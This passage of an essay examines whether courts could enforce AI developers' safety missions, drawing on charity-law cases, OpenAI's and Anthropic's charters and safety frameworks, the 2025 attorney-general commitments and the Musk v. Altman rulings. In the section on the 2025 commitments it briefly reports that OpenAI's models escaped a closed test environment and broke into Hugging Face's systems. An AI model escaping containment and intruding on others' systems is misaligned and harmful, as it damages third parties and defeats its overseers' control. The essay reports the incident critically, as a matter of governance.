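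The trustees also said that the two kinds of medicine hardly differed any more, so nothing important would change. Traynor treated this as a dispute about facts. The complaint alleged that the training of osteopaths depended on how much emphasis each subject received, and a trial would have to establish whether the new plan changed that emphasis. He did not find that anyone had betrayed the college, so Holt supports the claim that a court may try such a question but is not an example of a court answering one.

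### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

A court did answer the question 13 years later. Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles was a charity closely tied to an order of Franciscan nuns. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a company for 25 years, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The board planned to spend a substantial part of the rent on free clinics in poor districts of the city. The attorney general objected. The hospital and the order asked a court to declare the lease valid, and the trial judge did.

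The Court of Appeal reversed the trial court in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). Presiding Justice Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics would be a good use of the money, but he asked whether the charity's articles of incorporation allowed it to give up running a hospital. The name described a hospital, the listed purposes all centered on one, and the articles never mentioned clinics. The charity had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, had told three sets of tax authorities that this was its business, and had raised money from the public for it. Kaus held that the charity could run clinics only if it also kept running a hospital.

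The nuns had also argued that the court was interfering with religion. Kaus answered that judges must not decide which branch of a church holds the "true faith", but that this dispute was about a hospital's property, and a court could settle it without ruling on doctrine. Supporters of court enforcement could apply the same distinction to AI. A judge would let engineers decide which safety method is best, but would still read the charter and check where the money went.

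The same judgment dealt with a plainer matter of loyalty. Shortly after the lease, the order claimed $16 million from the hospital for the nuns' past work. The hospital's board unanimously accepted the claim as valid and settled it by promising $200 a month to every nun in the order over the age of 70, whether or not she had ever worked at Queen of Angels. There were 129 such nuns, so the first year would cost $309,600. The trial judge found that the order had made its claim honestly but without any reasonable basis. The hospital had paid whatever the order asked at the time, and none of the directors had heard of a further debt before June 1971. The payments would have diverted charitable assets, and Kaus agreed that the deal was invalid.

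Kaus took a different view of a fee for a director who was also the hospital's lawyer and had negotiated the lease. He called this combination of roles "legal and professional dynamite", but he let the fee stand, partly because the man appeared to have been scrupulous about things like disclosure. A judge can make that distinction without knowing anything about running hospitals.

### Trustees who asked for permission

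Two famous requests to depart from a founder's instructions had opposite results.

Beryl Buck left a fund for the needy and for other charitable work in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. All five wills she made between 1961 and 1973 limited the money to Marin. When she died in 1975, the fund consisted largely of oil shares that the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought them for more than $253 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, and the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served four other counties with greater needs. According to the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, its director, Martin Paley, later said that Buck was prudent and might have thought the fund was more than Marin could wisely use. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income elsewhere.

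Dale (1987) describes what followed in detail in *The Buck Trust*. The foundation relied on cy pres, the doctrine that lets a court redirect a gift whose purpose has become impracticable. It argued that spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable" because the money would do more good in neighboring counties, though it did not claim that Marin's needs had all been met. Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence of the other counties' needs because he saw the issue as whether the trust could still do its work in Marin.

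The foundation's own files suggested that it could. A year before the petition, Paley had written that worthwhile requests from Marin substantially exceeded the income, and that he expected this to last at least five more years. A consultant the foundation hired had concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs, and the foundation had not shown his study to the attorney general. To make its case, the foundation also had to call its own staff to testify that grants it had praised for years were inefficient. It gave up after nearly six months of trial and resigned from the trust. Other parties persisted with the request, and Thompson refused it in August 1986. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value".

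Dale warns against reading too much into this. The law on cy pres was already narrow, the foundation's lawyers knew they would probably have to change it on appeal, and nobody appealed. But the case shows that a judge can keep a trial about purpose from becoming a contest over which use of the money is best. A director who argued that a profitable product would do the world more good than safety research would get the same answer.

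Thompson could not avoid such contests entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* reported that in the next phase of the case he had to choose one or more large projects for Marin from 21 proposals, and that he would pick those most likely to benefit "all humankind". The newspaper attributed the phrase to Buck's will, though it does not appear in the clause that Dale quotes. OpenAI's mission uses nearly the same words. A judge can evidently make such a choice when the parties need someone to, but doing so has little to do with judging loyalty to a mission.

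The Barnes Foundation had a better argument for change, because it said it was running out of money. Albert Barnes set up the foundation in 1922 to teach people to appreciate art. When he died in 1951, he left it 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and many other paintings in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, with instructions that they stay exactly as he had hung them. In 2002 the foundation told a Pennsylvania court that it would soon be bankrupt. Three other foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved downtown. The Barnes asked for permission to move and to enlarge its board from five seats to 15.

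The legal question was whether the doctrine of deviation applied, as Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation* explains. Deviation lets a court change a charity's detailed instructions when following them would defeat its purpose, whereas cy pres replaces the purpose itself. Judge Stanley Ott began his first opinion by quoting the charter's educational purpose, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*. The evidence was mostly about money. After the first hearing, in 2003, Ott told the foundation that he needed more information. Three of the foundation's art students, who opposed the move, said it could survive by selling land or paintings from storage. After a second hearing, Ott found that such sales would not stop the "downward financial spiral", and he approved the move in December 2004, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by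 Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported. Many of the founder's other conditions stayed in force, and the new building had to reproduce his arrangement of the pictures, according to GlobeSt's *Barnes Collection to Join Philly's Museum Mile* (2004).

OpenAI made this type of argument in 2024 when it said it could no longer pay for its mission under its old structure. Ott's handling of the Barnes petition suggests that a court could respond by demanding accounts, asking about cheaper alternatives and sending the directors to find better evidence.

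The Barnes case also suggests how badly a court's review can go when no strong party opposes the change. The Barnes spent at least $1.5 million on the case and the students about $30,000. Ott heard the students only as friends of the court, who may offer a view but are not parties, so it was doubtful whether they could appeal. He had serious doubts about the fund-raising plans but approved them. When a citizens' group and the county asked him to reconsider, he ruled that neither had standing (*Court throws out suit to stop Barnes move*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008). In *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)*, Zaller offered as the kindest interpretation that Ott had recognized the power of the political, commercial and philanthropic interests behind the move. Ott's stated reasons were financial, and the foundation's money troubles were real, but a court can't easily test a claim of necessity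 when it hears only one well-funded account.

### The committees that never met

The most useful case for critics of an AI developer concerns how Sibley Memorial Hospital, a charity in Washington, D.C., managed its money. Its board set up a finance committee and an investment committee in 1960, but neither met until 1971. In the meantime the treasurer managed the money more or less alone and left a great deal of it in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks where some of the trustees held positions. One checking account that paid no interest usually held more than $250,000 and once held nearly $1 million.

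A group of patients sued, accusing the hospital's trustees of conspiring to enrich the banks and of breaching their duties of care and loyalty. The hospital objected that the patients had no right to sue, but Judge Gerhard Gesell held that they had "a sufficient special interest", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Rules on Who Can Sue Are Constantly Evolving* (1998).

Gesell decided both points after a full trial in *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He rejected the conspiracy claim because the patients had not proved an agreement. He found a breach of duty, even though he judged the trustees by the looser standard for company directors rather than the strict one for trustees. He held that directors may rely on experts but must supervise them. These trustees had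 testified that they routinely approved the treasurer's recommendations and rarely read the details of the audits critically. Several had repeatedly accepted election to an investment committee that did not meet for more than ten years. All of them had at some time voted for business with institutions in which they had an interest.

Gesell wrote that the hospital's patient care had been "superior" but still found against the trustees, because his findings did not depend on the quality of care. Similarly, if the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped meeting, or approved releases without opening the test reports, a judge could find a breach without deciding whether any of the models was dangerous.

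Gesell's remedy was mild. He did not remove anyone or award damages, noting that the trustees had not profited personally and that the hospital had already corrected many of the faults. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy, made the trustees disclose their links to banks, and required every new trustee to read his opinion. A similar order could make an AI developer restore a neglected committee, but it would not undo the release of a model.

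### When the change is hard to see

All this assumes that somebody can tell when directors have abandoned their purpose. The osteopathic trustees passed resolutions and changed the college's name. The board of Queen of Angels signed a 25-year lease, and both sides agreed that a clinic was not the same as a hospital. The trustees in the Buck and Barnes cases told a judge what they wanted to do. An AI developer can drift from safety without any such event. It can keep the word in its charter, go on publishing safety reports and employ a safety team, while giving the team less time, less computing power and less say over releases.

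The ruling on the Queen of Angels lease does little to help with that sort of drift, because it depended on two activities that everybody could tell apart. Safety work and commercial work at an AI company overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so a budget might show more spending on "safety" even though nobody was studying the riskiest questions. The Barnes ruling does not help either, since a court tests a claim of necessity only when somebody needs its permission, but it would matter again if a developer openly proposed to change its structure.

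Holt still supports the argument in part. Traynor thought a court could decide whether a college's emphasis had shifted within a single field, and critics of AI developers usually complain about emphasis. A judge could compare staff numbers, computing budgets and testing times before and after a certain date. But the three trustees could point to formal resolutions, and the opinion gives no guidance on how large a shift in emphasis would be a breach. The ruling on the nuns' pensions gives stronger support, because the board was paying money to people close to the charity without a good reason, which would have been wrong even if the hospital had carried on as before.

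The Buck case is more useful here for its evidence than for its rule. Directors who have drifted from their mission will seldom announce that they have found a better purpose, but they may have written something in private that contradicts their public statements, as Paley had about Marin's needs.

The Sibley case holds up best against the objection, because outsiders could not see the failure. The hospital treated its patients well for the whole decade in which nobody supervised its money. But neglect was much easier to prove than a corrupt purpose. The conspiracy claim failed even though the trustees had links to the banks that benefited, and the treasurer, who had made the decisions, died before the trial. A safety committee that met every month, read every report and approved every release would pass Gesell's test, even if its members had stopped caring about the mission.

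A plaintiff would also have to get far enough into a lawsuit to see the documents, which makes insiders valuable as plaintiffs. Traynor let the three trustees sue partly because fellow trustees are best placed to learn of a breach, while an attorney general may never hear of it. California's Supreme Court strengthened insiders' position in 2023, when it held that a charity's director who sues over such a breach may continue even if the other directors remove her from the board, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2023). OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so its directors may not be able to rely on the California rule.

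The legal form matters for the other cases too. Faegre Drinker's *The Charitable Trust Doctrine* notes that many courts outside California judge a charitable corporation by the state's nonprofit corporation statute, not by trust law. All five cases also concerned charitable assets. Because Anthropic is not a charity, a stockholder could borrow the reasoning about conflicts and neglect, but not the rule that assets must go to their original purpose.

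Honesty is the easiest of these matters to test when the drift is gradual, because a developer that keeps talking about safety makes statements that a judge can compare with its records. What the Queen of Angels board had told tax officials about the charity helped bind it to running a hospital. If a developer announced that outside experts had tested a model for a month, but its emails showed that they had been given a weekend, a judge could find the statement false without deciding whether a weekend was enough. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would be much harder to test.

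## Whether a safety mission is definite enough to be broken

A judge must know what a mission ruled out before she can find that directors betrayed it. This was easy in the Queen of Angels case, because everyone agreed that a clinic is not a hospital. AI developers' missions are much vaguer, and people who would leave safety decisions to boards think these missions are too vague for a court to enforce. Whether that view is right depends on which text a plaintiff relies on, because some are far more definite than others. A developer may have a purpose clause, published principles, a testing policy and, in OpenAI's case, an agreement with state officials.

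### OpenAI's purpose and the word "safely"

Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation as saying that its purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not to advance "the private gain of any person". The part about private gain is definite enough that a court would have little trouble finding a breach if the directors sold the Foundation's shares to a friend at half their value. The part about benefiting humanity is indefinite, because a director who wants to release a model early can argue that people will benefit sooner, and one who wants to wait can argue that they will benefit more from a safer model.

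Even so, the wording rules out the common argument that winning the race is itself the mission. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Directors therefore cannot use that argument to defend a reckless release, and a judge could reject it without hearing from an engineer.

OpenAI has to describe its mission in the annual tax return that American charities file. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares all nine returns. In the earliest, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and in those for 2022 and 2023, it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The return for 2024, which came out in November 2025, drops "safely" and has a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also drops a phrase about being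 "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier version.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thought it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission explicitly mentions it. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

The tax return is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes the mission but does not set it, and its new sentence matches the purpose in the articles. Under the 2025 commitments, the mission remains the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's description of that mission contains the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", so an attorney general could reasonably argue that safety is still part of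 it.

OpenAI also lost the word "safe" from its for-profit company's mission, where it was more useful. The old company's binding operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The PBC that replaced the old company took its mission from the nonprofit's certificate instead.

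Critics who follow OpenAI closely have reached opposite conclusions about whether its mission changed. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which assesses the company's first year under the commitments, accuses it of removing safety from its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) marked the company as compliant on the same point because nobody had announced a change since the restructuring. The *Report Card* relied on the tax return, while Not For Private Gain checked the commitments.

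### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

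The trigger in OpenAI's Charter would be hard to enforce in court, even though it includes a probability and a deadline. A plaintiff would have to prove that a rival was close to AGI, that it was closer than OpenAI, and that it was aligned with the right values, which the Charter does not define. OpenAI could always answer that the rival was not careful enough. The Charter also leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and calls the trigger only "typical", so the trigger is not binding.

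The probability might now be the easiest part to prove. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If anyone is that close, two years is a generous period. But his forecast was about OpenAI, and the promise never applies if OpenAI builds AGI first.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to step aside for a rival. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles that guide OpenAI's work and did not mention stepping aside. He came closest when he wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) again described its work as guided by the five principles, but in September the Charter was still on its website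 and still contained the promise.

Altman had committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI has dropped the promise, he has not kept that commitment, because the post does not mention the Charter.

The 2025 commitments give the Charter a role again, but a limited one. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the PBC will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Anyone can check whether the Charter is online, but it is much harder to check whether OpenAI uses its principles, at least until a rival comes close and OpenAI refuses to help. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions the office had won. But according to Not For Private Gain, the promise to assist a rival would bind the company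 only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

A plaintiff could still use the promise as evidence of what the mission means. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI told the public that this clause and its cap on investors' returns kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. The California judges in the college and hospital cases gave weight to what a charity had told outsiders about itself, and a court could treat the Charter the same way.

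### Anthropic's purpose and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's purpose clause has changed once, and only slightly. Its 2021 certificate committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 replaced those last words with "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to the programmer Simon Willison, who reproduces both versions from copies that a researcher obtained from the State of Delaware (Willison 2026). Neither version contains the word "safe", so a claim that Anthropic had abandoned safety would have to rest on "responsibly". A court would probably find a breach only if the directors did something that hardly anyone could call responsible.

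Anthropic has tried to make the clause more concrete. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promised to publish such a report every year. The first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Others are that the law backs up safe practice everywhere and that everyone shares in AI's benefits.

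These describe a better world, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic can bring about some of it only with partners. The third pillar includes democracies keeping their lead in AI, but nobody could blame Anthropic's directors for the loss of that lead alone. The report is more useful as a baseline, because stockholders will be able to see if Anthropic quietly drops a pillar next year or stops publishing a measure on which it did badly.

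Anthropic makes more specific promises in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an anonymous channel through which employees can report potential violations of that policy. A plaintiff who obtained these reports could use them as evidence of what employees thought the policy required.

A developer's safety framework is not part of its charter, and the developer can rewrite it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some revisions across the industry had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

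OpenAI's frameworks show a subtler way to retreat. In its main one, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further once the model reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous fields. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain found that the second document lacks the promise to stop, mostly covers models released to outsiders, and provides only that OpenAI may consult third parties, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits it to working with them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it files, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. OpenAI has therefore kept its stronger promises in the document that carries no such penalty.

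### The 2025 commitments

The agreement between OpenAI and the two attorneys general is the clearest attempt so far to make a safety mission checkable. Some terms in the six-page California version are as definite as those in a lease.

One rule requires the nonprofit to give the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and bill the nonprofit for their work.

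Other terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board but may not sit on it. A contract between the two companies must give the committee the right to approve or reject the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so its members cannot claim that they had no power to stop a model that met those thresholds.

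However, this commitment concerns the committee's power, and OpenAI can comply with it whether or not the committee uses that power well. Zico Kolter, the chair, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice. If it had never done so, OpenAI would still have kept the commitment. The agreement does not specify when the committee must say no.

The most ambitious rule concerns motives. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors can consider only the mission. This restriction may reduce the deference a judge gives them. The first difficulty in applying it is that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model presumably qualifies. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and has complained that the rule does not explicitly cover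 lobbying.

Another difficulty is that the rule binds directors, but other people make most of the decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI is obeying the rule. By its account, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

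All of this suggests poor judgement, but to prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the directors themselves made or approved one of these decisions, and that they did so for money or some other reason besides the mission.

The agreement also requires public reports, at least once a year, that "demonstrate" the PBC's progress toward its mission. It would be easy to prove that a report was missing but harder to prove that a report without substance broke the agreement, because the agreement does not list what a report must contain. OpenAI had not published its first report by early September 2026, but the agreement's first anniversary was still nearly two months away.

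Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. OpenAI's nonprofit signed it and the PBC did not, even though several promises are about what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish a report, the attorney general would presumably have to sue the nonprofit, its parent, for not making it comply.

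Delaware's terms are close to California's. The state's public summary mentions the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases, but does not mention annual reports, a fixed notice period or a court. The full Delaware statement does include the reports and the 21-day notice period, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents. Only the California version requires notice before moving a headquarters out of the state. Delaware's summary is a little firmer on the Charter, since it has the PBC "using the principles" to carry out the mission, not merely publishing them.

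The table sorts the main promises by how much a court could check.

| Promise | What would show a breach | Could a court check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | The list of directors at the deadline | Yes |
| OpenAI: 21 days' notice of specified changes | The dates of the notice and of the nonprofit's consent | Yes |
| OpenAI: the committee keeps its power to halt releases | A resolution or contract that removes the power | Yes, with access to the documents |
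| OpenAI: an annual public report that demonstrates progress | No report, or one without evidence | Partly |
| OpenAI: directors consider only the mission on safety | Minutes or messages in which directors weigh revenue | Partly |
| OpenAI: most PBC directors are independent | A majority of employees, or links to the company that the board ignored | Partly, because the PBC's board judges independence |
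| OpenAI: stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | Refusal to help a rival that OpenAI had itself described in those terms | Hardly |
| OpenAI: continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | An end to all such measures | Hardly |
| OpenAI: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Use of the charity for private gain | Hardly, apart from private gain |
| Anthropic: develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Conduct that no sensible person would call responsible | Hardly |

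Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought OpenAI's restructuring and had reason to look for a clear breach, did not record one when it reviewed 20 commitments in September. It marked OpenAI as compliant on five, such as keeping its headquarters in California. On eight others it could only presume compliance, usually because the relevant contract or meeting is private. It marked three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for independent directors. Whether OpenAI broke any of these three depends on private information or on judgement. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

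One of the promises not yet due was to find a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, with a deadline in late October. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the "bare minimum" and a suspected publicity move, but accepted that it met the requirement. When a promise is this definite, people who distrust each other can still agree on whether it was kept.

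### What happens when outsiders keep score

Two research teams have tried to turn developers' promises into scores. Their results are useful because a judge would face much the same task.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. They used the original wording to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then searched for what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it, and eleven companies scored zero on this.

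A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security. A court would not be limited to public evidence, because it could order a company to hand over the rest.

A court would also have trouble with the vagueness of the promises. One of the 30 questions was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The scorers sometimes disagreed, so they wrote more specific criteria as they went along. That is sensible in a study, but the companies had not agreed to the new criteria, and a company in court would object that it had promised only the vague version.

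Stelling and colleagues asked what the developers' frontier safety frameworks commit them to. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere did worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

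The criteria are demanding, and the scores partly reflect the researchers' view of what a framework ought to contain. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that a company's written commitments may not match what it does. A low score shows that a company promised little, not that it broke a promise.

Stelling and colleagues found that no company's safety framework scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, because the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with nothing to measure them by. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision. The researchers concluded that this wording makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. If specialists with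 the full text and plenty of time find this difficult, a judge with only the framework to go on would too.

### How to write a promise that a court can enforce

Both teams give advice that would help a plaintiff. Wang and colleagues want a commitment to state its specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company had met it. Stelling and colleagues prefer paired thresholds. If a model reaches a set level on a test of dangerous ability, the company must either show that its safeguards reach a matching level or stop.

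Suppose a developer promised to release no model until an outside evaluator had tested it for 20 working days and the safety committee had read the evaluator's report and voted. A judge could check the contract, the dates and the minutes. If the promise were in the developer's certificate of incorporation, the directors could not change it alone. None of this would prove that the model was safe or that the committee had thought hard about it, but the directors could no longer skip the step and call their conduct responsible.

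Precise promises become outdated. Altman wrote that OpenAI once worried about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry proved misplaced. A binding promise from that time might have caused years of legal work over a harmless model. He offers adaptability as a principle for this reason, and he has a point, since nobody in 2018 could have written a sensible list of tests for the models of 2026.

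The notice rule in the 2025 commitments may offer a way round this. A developer could keep the right to change its tests but promise to publish each change, with reasons, a fixed time before it takes effect. A judge would then only have to check whether the company had changed its tests in secret, or after it already had a model that failed them, and would not have to decide whether the new tests were better. Not For Private Gain describes a case of this sort. OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, but it classified its Astra model as critical for hacking before making the update, which it said would follow. A court could check the order of those events from their dates, though OpenAI had stated only an intention, not a duty.

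The harder problem is getting developers to make precise promises at all. OpenAI's earlier framework included a promise to stop, but OpenAI left it out when it wrote a framework that California could enforce. Any well-advised company will be tempted to do the same, because a precise promise could lose it a lawsuit that vague wording would not. OpenAI made its commitments on notice and on the second director because two attorneys general could withhold something it wanted until the wording was definite enough.

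## What Musk v. Altman decided and left open

Elon Musk gave the OpenAI nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 without a written agreement, so he had no precise promise to rely on when he sued. To win, he had to persuade a court that old emails and OpenAI's founding documents bound its leaders to a mission, and that they had abandoned it. After a three-week trial in the spring of 2026, a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, so it never decided either question. Before the verdict, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on who may bring such a claim and what evidence a jury may hear, and those rulings will probably be more useful to a future plaintiff than the verdict.

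### The attempt to stop the restructuring

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, including antitrust claims, and named Attorney General Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not answered his request to join the case as a plaintiff. In April 2025 Bonta declined to join.

OpenAI was then planning to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the plan until trial. To get one, a claimant normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, denied the request on 4 March in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary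 Injunction* (2025).

Musk had made four requests. Two concerned competition, and the judge found that he and his company xAI lacked either the evidence or the standing for them. Another accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, meaning that the charity did business with companies in which its own directors had a stake. California's statute lets the attorney general bring that claim. The charity, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general has authorized may also bring it if the attorney general is a party. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis had both left OpenAI's board, so the judge did not examine the deals.

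The remaining request depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. There was no contract or deed of gift, and Musk relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk also cited the September 2017 exchange in which Altman reassured him about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company. At a hearing in February, the judge had asked why Musk gave tens of millions of dollars with nothing in writing. His lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

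Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but called whether a trust existed a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. If one did exist, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and fairness would favour Musk, because Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intention of enriching themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes serious and irreparable harm. Musk therefore lost the motion mainly because he might have no trust to enforce, and she offered him an early trial on that claim.

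By the time the trial began, OpenAI had dropped the plan that Musk had asked the court to stop and had completed its October 2025 restructuring instead. Musk now had to ask the court to undo years of investment, which is much harder than forbidding a conversion with a short order.

### Whether a donor may sue

The case shrank before trial. Gonzalez Rogers put the competition claims, and OpenAI's own claims against Musk, into a second phase. On 1 May 2025 she dismissed some of the other claims and kept the rest, according to Midpage's case summary (2025). She required Musk to choose between his claim that the founders had an implied contract with him and his claim for unjust enrichment, which is a claim to recover a benefit the defendant has no right to keep. In October he gave up the contract claim. OpenAI (2025) then asked for summary judgment on the four claims left against it, which were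 breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment.

A judge can decide claims without a trial, by summary judgment, when the important facts are not in real dispute. She must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 15 January, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Musk was entitled to a trial on all four claims.

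OpenAI first argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, said that the person who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the equivalent section of the third edition, published in 2012, allows such suits. California's Supreme Court had relied on the older edition in the osteopathic college case, and OpenAI argued that the state had never adopted the newer rule. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because California courts routinely follow the updated text. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university did not appoint a qualified surgeon, and a California appeal court let the donor sue.

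OpenAI's second argument was that Musk had not given it the money directly. His early gifts went through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets a tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money. The donor can recommend which charities should receive it, but the fund doesn't have to follow the recommendation. OpenAI said that by giving up ownership of the money, Musk had also given up his right to complain.

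The judge held that Musk had not lost his right to sue by giving through donor-advised funds. He had recommended the gifts to OpenAI, the funds had made them, and he was suing the charity that received the money for ignoring the terms. She distinguished an earlier case in which a donor had sued the fund itself over its fees. She wrote that ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce. The decision matters beyond Musk because many wealthy donors give through such funds.

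She also held in a footnote that California's charity statute applied to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI had argued that it did not, but she reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters there and had allegedly broken its duties there. The older charity cases leave this question open, and her ruling settles it only for her own court.

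The last argument was over whether Musk's gifts were for a specific purpose. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, not for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said that Musk had simply supported its work. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source, meaning that it would let anyone use its technology, and that it would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that a condition can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does, and she left it to the jury to decide whether Musk had attached these conditions.

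Neither of those terms mentions safety, but at trial Musk's side described the purpose as the safe development of AI on an open-source basis. A verdict for Musk might still have rested on the nonprofit structure or on open source alone. Open source can also conflict with safety, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. A donor's lawsuit enforces the terms of the donor's gift, which may differ from the mission the public cares about.

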